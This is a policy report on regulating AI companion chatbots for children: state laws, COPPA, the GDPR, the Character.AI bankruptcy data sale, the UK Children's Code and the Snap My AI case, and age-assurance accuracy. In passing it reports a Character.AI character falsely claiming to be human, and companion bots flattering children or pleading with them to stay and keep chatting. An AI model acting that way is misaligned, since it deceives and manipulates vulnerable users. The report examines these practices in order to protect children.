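Counts of states with these laws differ. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse counts 12 states with some form of consumer chatbot safety law as of July 2026, including California and New York. MultiState counts 12 states that enacted companion chatbot laws in 2026 alone. If California and New York are not among those 12, their 2025 laws bring the total to 14. The autumn signings did not change the total, because both states already had a law.

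Counts of state chatbot laws differ partly because people include different kinds of law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) lists five states with chatbot laws from 2025: California, New York, New Hampshire, Utah and Maine. Gluck and Fryc, who track the bills for the Forum, separate companion chatbots from other chatbots and from those that offer mental health support. Tennessee, for example, prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. This protects some of the same children, but it is not a companion chatbot law like California's.

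Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that this patchwork will complicate compliance without properly protecting children. She counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026. She also objects that legislators have copied age checks, content restrictions and bans from social media rules, although chatbots are very different products. She thinks these measures inconvenience adults and cut children off from useful tools. She advises against relying on warning labels and against making a "scapegoat" of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user.

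Ambrose would rather have Congress require devices to offer a "child flag", which a parent could switch on once to tell apps and websites that the user is underage. She also favours parental controls, clear definitions with exemptions, and more research. California's Adam's Law has more in common with these proposals than her criticism might suggest, since it uses age information from operating systems and app stores and lets parents adjust its time limits. The disagreement is largely about defaults, because California protects children even if their parents do nothing, whereas the flag would depend on a parent switching it on.

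Supporters answer that children are already being harmed and that Congress has not acted. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law in the state Assembly, said legislators could no longer tell parents that they were "not taking the safety of their children seriously" (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). The Assembly passed the bill unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups. In a statement released by Senator Steve Padilla's office, Adam Raine's parents said companies had "unleashed" companion chatbots on children with inadequate protection.

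The objection that companies face a patchwork of state laws is weak for reminders. A company can comply in Washington and the other states by sending all users Washington's hourly notice with an added suggestion to take a break. Gluck expects some companies to standardise in this way. The objection is much stronger where following the strictest rule in one state makes it harder to comply in another. For example, Oregon's law calls for a chatbot to respond differently when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts, while New York's restricts a chatbot's use of what the same user said the day before.

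The states could reduce both the conflict and the lost benefits by using a separate definition of covered chatbots for each duty. A crisis protocol is easy to provide and useful on any chatbot that children confide in, so it should apply to general-purpose chatbots as well. Bans on characters, memory and expressions of affection have greater drawbacks, and states could limit them to products sold as companions or to conversations that have developed into a relationship.

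## Children's data: COPPA, the GDPR and stored conversations

New York restricts what a companion chatbot may store about a child because the chatbot could use that information to deepen the relationship. Data protection law regulates the same information on the principle that a company should not collect or keep a child's data without good grounds. COPPA, the main American law of this kind, regulates how companies handle data, not what their chatbots say. A company that got a parent's consent, stored every conversation securely and deleted it on time would not breach COPPA if its chatbot recommended a starvation diet to a nine-year-old.

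### How COPPA works

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, writes the detailed rules under COPPA and enforces them. State attorneys general can also sue, but parents can't.

COPPA covers services aimed at children under 13, including smart toys, according to FTC guidance. It also covers a general-audience service once the company has actual knowledge that a particular user is under 13. A company cannot turn a children's service into a general-audience one by writing a minimum age into its terms, because the FTC also considers the service's subject matter, characters, advertising and actual audience.

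Personal information includes names, addresses, photographs, voice recordings, precise locations and identifiers used to track a device. It also includes anything a child reveals about herself or her parents if the company links it to one of these. A chat log stored under a child's account therefore counts, even if the child never types her name.

A company that COPPA covers must:

1. publish a privacy policy and tell the parent directly what it wants to collect and why;
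2. get verifiable parental consent before collecting anything, for example through a card payment or a check of the parent's identity document;
3. let the parent see the data, have it deleted and stop further collection;
4. keep the data secure, and delete it once the purpose for collecting it has ended.

Consent is not required in a few narrow cases. For example, a toy can record a child's question without it if the recording is used only to answer the question and the company deletes it immediately. A toy that stores what a child says for use in later conversations would not qualify.

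In January 2025 the FTC set the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation, a figure it normally raises each year for inflation. If a court counted one violation for each of 2,000 children, the maximum would be about $106 million.

### A user types "I'm in fourth grade"

Suppose a girl opens an account with a general-purpose chatbot whose terms require users to be at least 13. She enters a false year of birth, asks for help with long division, and types "I'm in fourth grade", which in the United States usually means she is nine or ten.

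COPPA's rules do not define actual knowledge. FTC guidance says the answer to a question such as "What grade are you in?" can provide it, but the guidance describes a service that "asks for – and receives" the information, whereas this girl volunteered it. An older FTC guide, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, is broader. It says a general-audience site need not investigate its visitors' ages, but "otherwise collecting" information that establishes a visitor is under 13 triggers the duty to get consent.

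The FTC has told message board operators that they do not acquire knowledge that a user is a child from a post nobody at the company has noticed, but may do so if they monitor posts or someone alerts them. A chatbot's software processes every message, but employees read very few. No court appears to have decided whether processing by software is enough to give the company that knowledge.

The case for actual knowledge gets stronger as the company does more with the message. If the chatbot explains long division and the conversation ends there, the company can reasonably argue that it lacked actual knowledge. That argument becomes very weak if the memory feature saves "user is in fourth grade" to her account, because the company's own records then describe her as a child. It fails if an employee reads the conversation, or if the company acts on an age prediction system's finding that the account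 belongs to a child under 13.

The sentence might also be untrue, or part of a story that a teacher is writing. The company could find out by asking the user's age, but if a child answered honestly, the company would have actual knowledge and all the duties that follow, so COPPA gives companies a reason not to ask.

Once the company knows, it must get a parent's consent or stop collecting her data. Most companies that ban under-13s have no system for parental consent, so in practice they would close the account. They would then have to deal with three sets of records:

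- The log has to go, although the company may briefly keep a parent's contact details in order to ask for consent.
- The memory feature's notes have to go too, because "likes horses, in fourth grade" is still information about her after the conversation it came from has disappeared.
- Any copy of her messages in a training dataset has to come out before the company trains on it again.

If the company has already trained a model on her messages, it cannot simply find and delete them there, because training spreads each message's influence across billions of numbers. COPPA's rules do not mention trained models, but in 2022 the FTC made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms it had built with data its Kurbo diet app had collected from children without their parents' consent. A chatbot company that trained its model before it learned the girl's age has a better defence than WW had,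 but it would lose that defence if it used the same log again after learning her age.

### The 2025 amendments

The FTC published amended COPPA rules on 22 April 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply, according to Hunton's *FTC Publishes Final COPPA Rule Amendments* (2025). Personal information now includes biometric identifiers. *The FTC's Updated COPPA Rule* (Dupree and Saeedi, 2025) lists fingerprints, iris patterns and voiceprints (measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker). Recordings of a child's voice were already covered, so the change matters most for products that tell children apart by voice, such as a doll that can distinguish two sisters.

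Parents can now let a service collect their child's data without letting it disclose the data to third parties. The company needs separate consent for disclosure unless it is "integral" to the service. The FTC does not regard disclosure for training AI as integral, according to Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)*.

Many companion apps use a model run by another company. Sending a child's message to that company is presumably integral to the service, because the app cannot reply without doing so. Letting the company train its next model on the message is not integral, so a parent can refuse the training and the child can still use the app.

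The point about AI is in the FTC's commentary (Data Protection Report, 2025), and Morrison Foerster describe it as a rule about disclosure. A company that trains its own model on children's conversations doesn't disclose them to a third party. It still needs a parent's consent to use the data, but apparently not the separate consent that a smaller rival using another company's model would need. This gives the largest AI companies an advantage, even though the conversations are used to train a model in both cases.

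The amendments also ban companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. The FTC had already taken this position against Amazon, which agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million after it kept children's Alexa voice recordings for years, partly to improve its speech recognition. The ban protects a child less while she is still using a companion chatbot, because the company can say that the chatbot is meant to remember her. It should matter more after she stops using the app, which may still hold years of her private conversations. A bill known as COPPA 2.0 would extend these protections to teenagers.

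### What the FTC has done so far

The FTC's recent COPPA cases concern toys, videos and social networks, but two of them are relevant to chatbot companies. According to the FTC's list of cases, the robot toy maker Apitor settled allegations that its app let a third party in China collect children's locations without parental consent. A toy company is therefore responsible for other companies' software that it builds into its products. The same reasoning would apply to a company that puts another company's language model in a toy.

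Disney agreed to pay $10 million over videos it had posted on YouTube, and a federal judge approved the order in December 2025. YouTube serves a general audience, but these videos were for children, and the FTC alleged that Disney had allowed the collection of viewers' data without telling parents or getting their consent. COPPA can apply to part of a service, so a general character platform that offers a cartoon pony might have duties under COPPA towards everyone who chats with that character.

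The largest recent settlement, TikTok's, is not final. The company agreed to pay $400 million over claims that it had violated children's privacy law, according to CBS News' *TikTok to pay $400 million to settle claims*. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier order against the company.

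The FTC does not appear to have brought a COPPA case against a generative AI service. One reason is probably COPPA's actual knowledge standard, since the most popular chatbots officially exclude children under 13 and the FTC would have to prove what each company knew about particular children.

In September 2025 the FTC instead ordered Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, to provide information about their companion chatbots, according to SiliconANGLE's *FTC questions OpenAI, Meta and others over child protections in AI companions* (2025). It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The companies'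 own tests could help show how often children receive harmful replies, but more than a year later the FTC does not seem to have published a report.

The FTC began a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in summer 2026. It concerns the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies* (2026), a summary of reports by CBS News and ABC News. The Act has no age limit and applies whether or not a company collects data, so the FTC could use it against a company that falsely advertises a companion as safe for 15-year-olds.

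COPPA also used to discourage age checks, because a company that scanned faces to identify users under 13 would be collecting some children's data without their parents' consent. On 25 February 2026 the FTC announced that it would not bring COPPA cases against general-audience services that collect data solely to determine a user's age. To qualify, companies must use reasonably accurate methods, keep the data secure and use it for nothing else, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. PPC Land points out that this is an enforcement choice, not legal immunity, and that it lasts only until the FTC amends its rules or withdraws the statement.

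The policy removes one reason not to check ages, but another remains: a company that checks gains actual knowledge of which users are children. IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices* quotes Julie Dawson of Yoti, a company that sells age checks, who hopes further rules will start to resolve this "paradox". The most direct solution would be to replace the actual knowledge test with Oregon's "reason to believe" test.

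### The GDPR: every child, but no automatic parental consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not the company knows a user is a child. If the fourth-grader lived in Milan, it would protect her data starting with her first message, and would still protect it when she was 15. The UK kept a nearly identical law after leaving the EU.

The GDPR requires a lawful basis for every use of personal data. A chatbot company has three realistic options:

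- Consent: a child can consent to an online service from the age of 16, or from a lower age that her country has chosen, which can't be below 13. Italy chose 14 and the UK 13. A parent must consent for younger children.
- Contract: the company argues that it needs the data to provide the service the user signed up for.
- Legitimate interests: the company argues that its reasons for using the data outweigh the user's interests, which count for more if the user is a child.

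The GDPR's age of consent matters only if a company relies on consent, so a company that relies on a contract to store conversations does not need a parent's permission under that rule. Relying on a contract is risky, however, because children often cannot make binding contracts. A message about depression is also health data, for which a company usually needs explicit consent, and the company behind a companion app can't know which messages will be about depression until users send them.

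The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, was the first to use the GDPR against a companion chatbot. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, but did not check their ages. The Garante found that Luka could not rely on a contract with children, because they could not make one under Italian law. It fined Luka €5 million in 2025. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists weak age verification among the grounds for the fine.

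The Garante brought a broader case against OpenAI. It blocked ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023 and announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate lawful basis, and that the lack of age checks exposed children under 13 to unsuitable replies. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, so the decision may not be a reliable precedent for other companies.

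In both cases the authority was worried about what the chatbots told children, which the GDPR does not regulate directly. It acted through the rules on lawful basis and age checks, almost three years before California's first companion chatbot law took effect. But a company can satisfy those rules by checking ages and changing its paperwork. The rules do much less to protect a 15-year-old if the company knows her age and its chatbot still flirts with her.

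### What happens to the conversations when a company fails

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell Character.AI. The platform held the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million whose users were registered as minors, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

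US bankruptcy law lets a failed company sell personal data if its privacy policy allows this. If the policy does not, the court must appoint an independent ombudsman to advise it on privacy before approving the sale. The rule dates from 2005 and follows the failure of Toysmart, an online toy shop that tried to sell its customer list, including children's details, after promising never to share such data. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid to have the list destroyed.

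Character Technologies argued that its policy already permitted a transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) reports that the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for a privacy ombudsman. The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider one, but the court later ordered the appointment.

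The first bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, incorporated the day before Character Technologies selected it. It offered $10 million for the app and its data, and the judge made the company reveal that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the bid (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, Fortune). Forty-two attorneys general objected. Oregon's Department of Justice warned that the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data.

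Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, but on different terms. The buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or data, according to the company's own announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Adults' chat histories will transfer with the platform. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, so these terms are not yet final.

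Leaving out the minors' accounts is an improvement, but the company can leave out only the minors it knows about. A 13-year-old who gave 2004 as his birth year may be listed as an adult in its records, in which case his conversations will go to the buyer. The announcement also does not explain what will happen to the 2.1 million accounts that stay behind. Character Technologies may have to preserve some of those records as evidence for lawsuits and state investigations, while it has few staff left to protect them.

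The sale also includes the company's AI models. If Character Technologies trained them on children's conversations, removing the accounts will not remove what the models learned. Jones (2026) argued in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should pause the sale until it could establish how the company had built its models and whether the company had a right to the data. During a pause, an app loses users and value while its creditors wait, but a court cannot easily recall a model after a buyer has copied it.

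The buyer could also undo protections unrelated to data. Character.AI's limits on chat for under-18s are voluntary, and the states fear that a new owner could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The judge could make the limits a condition of the sale. The data would be better protected by requiring a company to delete old conversations with children before it fails, while it still has the staff to do so.

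## Age-appropriate design codes

An age-appropriate design code is a set of standards for online services that children are likely to use. It governs features and default settings, such as whether a companion app stores conversations, and leaves individual pieces of content to other laws. The UK enforces its code through data protection law. Several US states have also passed codes, and some enforce them through consumer law. Companies can be fined for breaking a design code, whereas Character.AI's limits on chat for under-18s are voluntary.

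### The UK Children's Code

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote the first of these codes, and companies have had to follow it since September 2021. The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022), usually known as the Children's Code, contains 15 standards. It is not a separate law, but the ICO and the courts must take it into account when they decide whether a company has broken the UK GDPR. Fines for serious breaches can reach £17.5 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

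The Code covers online services that under-18s are more likely than not to use, even if the company aims them at adults. It can cover a chatbot that does not search the web or let users share content. The hypothetical revision app that falls outside the Online Safety Act would come under the Code because it handles its teenage users' personal data.

The Code applies to general wellbeing apps but not to online counselling services, so the maker of a chatbot for depressed teenagers has a reason to call it counselling. The Code also does not apply to toys that keep all their data on the device, so a doll that ran a small language model offline would be exempt, whatever it said to a child.

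Parliament has since put part of this approach into binding law. Section 81 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires companies to build "children's higher protection matters" into their services, as DLA Piper's *Protecting children online* (2026) explains. In practice, they must consider how best to protect and support children, whose needs differ with age. The ICO expects companies that already follow the Code to comply, according to its guidance, *What should our general approach be to handling children’s personal information?*

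### What the standards require of a chatbot

The first standard requires companies to make the best interests of the child a primary consideration when they design a service. Companies may still make money, but the ICO thinks their commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy. The developer of a companion app could not justify a feature that draws out children's secrets solely on the grounds that it keeps them talking.

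Persistent memory raises the most questions under the Code. A company may collect only the data it needs for the part of the service a child is knowingly using. A chatbot helping a child with fractions, for example, does not need to remember that the child's parents are separating. Privacy settings must also be high by default, so memory should normally stay off until the child turns it on.

The exception is data that the core service cannot work without. A companion app could argue that memory is essential to its core service because companionship depends on remembering past conversations. The ICO says it will look "very carefully" at such claims, and this one would be weak for any app that worked before the company added memory.

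A chatbot that uses what it remembers to predict a child's interests or feelings is profiling the child. Profiling must also be off by default, and a company that offers it must protect the child from harmful results. The ICO holds companies responsible for content they serve to a child based on the child's personal data. If a chatbot stores a girl's worries about her weight and a week later offers her a diet plan she did not ask for, the ICO could treat the plan as a harmful use of her data, even though it does not regulate content as such.

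The standard on nudge techniques bans design that leads children to give up unnecessary data or weaken their privacy settings, including design that exploits "human affirmation needs". A chatbot character that replies "You're so brave, tell me more" whenever a child confides in it may well breach the standard. Praise that does not ask the child for anything, such as "Your poem is brilliant", would not breach it.

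Messages that draw a user back are easier to challenge. The ICO lists "timed notifications that respond to inactivity" among the practices that may harm children. A companion app that sends a child "I miss you" after detecting that he has not opened it for several days fits that description. Companies should also present the choice to stay or leave neutrally, without suggesting that a child will lose out by leaving. These rules apply only where the company uses personal data, so a message sent to every user at the same time might not be covered.

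The Code has no standard on whether a chatbot may pose as a person. Phillips records in *The Ticker Tape* that a Character.AI character answered "Yes, I am" when asked in November 2026 whether it was human. A child who believes this is unlikely to understand that a company is storing what she writes, so the ICO could object indirectly, under the transparency standard. Washington's chatbot law deals directly with chatbots that pose as people.

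The ICO's example of a connected toy is a talking teddy bear that sends a child's words to the company's servers to personalise its replies. The bear should show when it is recording, for instance with a light, and families should be able to switch off the connection. A toymaker remains responsible even if it buys the online part from another company.

### The My AI case

The ICO's main case on chatbots and children concerned Snapchat's My AI. Snap released it to paying UK subscribers on 27 February 2023 and to all UK users on 19 April. The ICO met Snap the next day and soon asked for its data protection impact assessment, in which a company describes how it will use personal data, what harm could result and how it will reduce the risk. The GDPR requires one before any high-risk use of data. Snap declined to share its assessment until the ICO issued a formal notice.

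Snap then produced four versions of its risk assessment. In all four, it rated the risk to 13- to 17-year-olds as high even after its safeguards, and recorded that it accepted this risk. A company that finds such a risk must consult the ICO before it starts processing the data, and Snap had not done so.

On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over My AI. According to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), a final notice might have required Snap to withdraw My AI from UK users until it had properly assessed the risks. The ICO had provisionally found that Snap failed to assess advertising to teenagers, the large-scale handling of sensitive data, and the chance that teenagers would not understand how a new technology used what they told it. The first notice users saw had warned them not to share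 confidential information, but Snap removed that warning without recording why.

Snap submitted a much more detailed fifth assessment on 22 November. It addressed each standard of the Children's Code in turn and listed seven risks, including that teenagers might rely on My AI for emotional support and become isolated or lonely. Snap also set out measures specifically for teenagers. It tells OpenAI, whose model generates the replies, whether a user is under 18, based on the lower of the user's stated and estimated ages. Snap later let parents switch My AI off.

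The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (21 May 2024) found that the fifth assessment met the legal requirements, so the ICO had no grounds for an order. The ICO also accepted Snap's explanation that it had written "high" by mistake instead of "medium". A senior executive had signed a statement saying so, although the mistake had survived four versions of what Snap called a rigorous process.

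The case showed that a company must explain a chatbot's particular risks to children, and that one-word ratings without reasons are not enough, but it settled little else. The ICO made no final finding that the first four assessments had broken the law. It did not decide whether Snap had a lawful basis for using the conversations, or whether it could keep them for the life of an account. It also took no view on Snap's claim that users would be "more tentative" with My AI than with older services, although an internal Snap document had described an "AI best friend".

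Snap called My AI "off by default" because it collected data only from people who used it. However, non-paying users could not remove it from the top of their chat list, and the decision contains no criticism of this.

In its closing announcement, *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told the industry to deal with such risks before releasing products. Snap had taken almost nine months after launch to produce an adequate assessment, and paid no fine. Companies may now be more likely to be fined. The ICO has since fined Reddit, partly because it allowed teenagers to use its service but had not assessed the risks to children before 2025, as described in Mondaq's *ICO continues to show teeth when it comes to protecting children’s data*.

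### Guidance since the case

The current text of the Code dates from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the ICO has yet to revise it. The ICO is preparing a statutory code on AI that will include good practice on children's data, according to Mondaq. Until that code is published, companies must work out for themselves how standards written for games and social networks apply to a chatbot's memory or expressions of affection.

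In October 2026 the ICO named ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, that had changed or agreed to change how they handle personal data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). It is still investigating an eleventh company, xAI, over Grok. The ten developers' changes include clearer information and stronger ways for people to exercise their rights. These are useful, but young teenagers are unlikely to read even a clear privacy notice.

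5Rights' *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* argues that stronger enforcement of the existing Code is critical. The My AI case partly supports this, because Snap improved its assessment only under threat of an order. But more enforcement would not fill the Code's gaps on personas and on flattery that isn't used to collect data.

### An impact assessment for one feature

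Suppose a company wants to add a memory feature to its companion app, and a 14-year-old girl has told a character there that her father drinks. Before launching the feature, the company has to state its purpose. The ICO does not accept catch-all purposes such as "providing a personalised service". A better purpose would be to let the character refer to earlier conversations so that the girl does not have to repeat herself. That would justify storing the title of a book she is reading, but hardly her father's drinking.

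The company then rates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be, and records what it will do. An honest assessment might look like this:

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Mitigation | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her father or a hacker reads the secret | Possible | Severe | Keep secrets about family, health and sex out of the memory; delete the rest after 30 days | Medium |
| The character uses the secret to keep her talking | Probable | Significant | Leave memory off by default; never use it in notifications or replies to a goodbye | Medium |
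| She stops confiding in anyone else | Possible | Severe | Suggest people she could talk to; review the feature with child psychologists | Unclear, possibly high |

The first risk remains above low because the software will miss some secrets. If 50,000 children each confide 20 secrets and the software catches 95%, 50,000 of the million secrets will still enter the chatbot's memory. Leaving out health information could also leave the chatbot with no record of suicidal messages, as New York's memory rule might, unless the company stored them separately for use only by its crisis protocol.

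The third risk is the hardest to rate because nobody has good evidence on how often it happens. If the company cannot justify lowering its rating below high, it must either consult the ICO before launch or not offer the feature to children.

The ratings are less precise than they appear. Snap rated the chance that My AI would handle sensitive data as "probable" and the severity as "significant", and called the overall risk medium. It gave the same two ratings to the risk that teenagers would see unsuitable content, but called that risk high. An assessment is useful mainly because the company must write down its reasons, which a regulator can then challenge.

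### The American codes

California passed the first American code in 2022 and modelled it closely on the UK's. Maryland, Nebraska and Vermont followed with their own versions.

| State | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Assess risks to children before launch; high-privacy defaults; no profiling by default; no use of data known to be materially harmful to children | Federal courts have blocked some or all of it since 2023 |
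| Maryland | Similar assessments and defaults; design and data use must serve children's best interests | Took effect in October 2024 |
| Nebraska | Protective defaults, and tools to limit time and features that prolong use | Took effect in January 2026 |
| Vermont | Design and data use must not cause minors foreseeable emotional distress or compulsive use | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

These definitions can cover a standalone chatbot because they apply to online services generally, whether or not users share content. The California and Maryland codes cover any online service, product or feature that children are likely to access, but only if the company meets a size threshold, such as its revenue or the number of people whose data it holds. A company with a small companion app could fall below those thresholds. Vermont's code applies to companies that get most of their revenue from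 online services, so it might not cover a toymaker that sells talking dolls in shops.

Vermont's duty may be the most demanding for a companion app. If a 15-year-old talks to a character until midnight every night, that might count as compulsive use, and the company could not defend itself just by showing that it had stored her data securely.

### Does regulating design avoid regulating speech?

Supporters of design codes argue that the codes regulate how a product works rather than what anyone says on it. The argument is convincing for rules on memory, default settings and the timing of notifications, because those rules apply whatever a chatbot character talks about.

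The argument fails when the feature is the wording of the chatbot's replies. When a character tells a boy it will be lonely if he goes to bed, a regulator can find a breach only by reading that message and judging its likely effect on him. The company can comply only by changing what its chatbot writes.

Vermont's legislators tried to regulate design without regulating content. Under their code, the content of the media a minor views cannot by itself establish emotional distress or compulsive use. That works reasonably well for a video app, where a regulator can separate endless scrolling from the videos. On a companion app, most of what could distress or captivate a child is the text of the chatbot's replies. If those replies count as media, Vermont's duty covers little more than features such as memory and notifications. Otherwise, the state is regulating the wording of replies, which the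 legislators tried to avoid.

Regulators could avoid part of the problem by examining how a company builds its chatbot. A company that trains its model to prefer replies that lengthen conversations has made a commercial decision, which its documents will probably record. A ban on training for that goal would not single out any opinion or subject. But it would not eliminate every plea for the user to stay, because a model can also learn such pleas from the novels in its training data.

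## How a service works out who is a child

A company can leave a chatbot's memory off for all users without knowing their ages, but it has to work out which users are children if it wants to give only children an hourly reminder or keep only children out of sexual role-play. The methods for doing this are called age assurance. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* distinguishes verification against documents, estimation from physical features, and inference from existing information. Several large chatbot companies rely mainly on inference, which they call age prediction.

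### What each method takes in and how a child beats it

| Method | What it takes in | What the service learns | How a child can beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A date of birth the user types | That date | Type an earlier year |
| Photo ID | A picture of a passport or licence, usually with a selfie to match | Whether the holder is old enough, and sometimes the date of birth | Borrow the document of a sibling who looks similar |
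| Bank check | Permission to ask the user's bank | Whether the bank's records show an adult | Use a parent's login |
| Mobile operator check | A phone number | Whether the operator has removed its content filter | Use a phone on a parent's unfiltered contract |
| Credit card check | Card details | Whether the card is valid, which implies an adult holder | Use a parent's card |
| Facial age estimation | A selfie or short video | An estimated age, or a yes or no | Look older, or show the camera another face |
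| Device or app store signal | An age someone entered when setting up the device | An age range | Enter a false age, or borrow an adult's device |
| Age prediction | Account history and patterns of use | A likelihood that the user is under 18 | Open a new account, or behave like an adult |

Wiggin's *Age assurance* describes how the bank, photo ID and mobile operator checks work in the UK. These checks are hard for a child to fool without an adult's help, whether or not the adult means to give it, but they are much less useful for a minimum age of 16 than for one of 18. Global Dating Insights' *Ofcom releases report on age assurance implementation* notes that credit card checks do not suit 16- and 17-year-olds, and many people of that age have no driving licence.

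California has chosen to rely on age signals from users' devices. Governor Newsom signed the Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, in October 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. An operating system must ask whoever sets up an account for the user's age, then pass an age range to any app that requests it. The ranges are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. A developer that receives the signal is treated as knowing the user's age range, so it can no longer protect itself by not asking users their age.

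AB 1043 doesn't require anyone to show a document. If a mother enters her nine-year-old daughter's real age when setting up the girl's tablet, every app on it that requests the user's age will receive the answer "under 13", and none will need to scan her face or check her passport. If the girl sets up the tablet herself and claims to be 30, those apps will all receive the same false answer. A chatbot may also receive no useful information about her age if she uses it in a browser on a family laptop.

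### The UK standard

Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024) sets four criteria for highly effective age assurance:

- Technical accuracy: the method gives the right answer in laboratory tests.
- Robustness: it still works in real use, including against tricks that children can easily find.
- Reliability: it gives reproducible results from trustworthy evidence.
- Fairness: it avoids bias, and its developers have tested it on people as varied as its users.

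Ofcom accepts that photo ID matching, facial age estimation, digital identity services, email-based age estimation, and bank, credit card and mobile operator checks can meet this standard. It rules out self-declaration and debit cards, which children can hold. An accepted method can still fail if a company sets it up badly. For example, a selfie check that accepts a photograph of an adult in place of the user is not robust, even if it is accurate in the laboratory.

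Ofcom has not set a minimum accuracy, such as 99%, though it may do so later, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on age checks to protect children online*. This leaves room for better methods, but a small companion app has no set target and may not learn that its check is inadequate until Ofcom investigates. Yoti, a company that sells face checks, complained that Ofcom did not require liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera (Biometric Update's *Yoti responds to Ofcom's guidance on age checks for porn sites*). Yoti has a commercial interest in that requirement, but a check without liveness detection is easy to fool.

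### How accurate are face checks?

A facial age estimator is a model trained on photographs of people whose ages are known. It estimates a person's age from their face, and the service compares the estimate with its age limit. The best public figures for ages near 13 and 16 come from an Australian trial, mostly of school students, reported in the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial, Part D* (2025). The table gives the share of people of each age whom the systems let through.

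| True age | Passed a check for 13 or over | Passed a check for 16 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 63% | 25% (all under-13s) |
| 13 | 76% | 38% |
| 14 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 99% | 91% |
| 18 | Over 99% | 98% |

These results show that a face scan alone is a poor way to enforce an age limit of 13 or 16. In a class of thirty 15-year-olds, about 22 would pass as 16. The systems' estimates were typically wrong by about two and a half years at these ages. The figures for 16 leave out two providers whose results were consistently bad.

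The Age Check Certification Scheme's account of its trial is more positive than the figures justify. It says that checks for 13 or over reliably reject 11- and 12-year-olds, but the systems accepted 47% of the 11-year-olds and 63% of the 12-year-olds. The Free Speech Union of Australia objects that the trial had only one peer reviewer, whom the trial team appointed, and that some members resigned in protest. These are reasonable complaints about how the trial reached its conclusions, but its tables are more useful to critics of face checks than to supporters.

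The usual remedy is a buffer. A service with a limit of 18 might accept anyone who looks 21 or older, refuse anyone who looks under 15, and ask everyone in between for another form of proof. This works fairly well at 18, because most adults are much older. Tests by NIST, the US standards institute, include a "Challenge 25" measure, which is the share of minors whom an algorithm judges to be over 25. The best algorithm in May 2026 made this error for 1.7% of minors, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. If a service used that algorithm with a threshold of 25, most people aged 18 to 24 would need to prove their age some other way.

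A buffer works badly when the minimum age is 16. A service that accepts only people who look at least 19 will send most 16- and 17-year-olds to a second check, and they are the people least likely to have a credit card or a licence. The UK government's planned ban on under-16s using social media depends on solving this problem, and Ofcom published a *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) on 29 October for that purpose.

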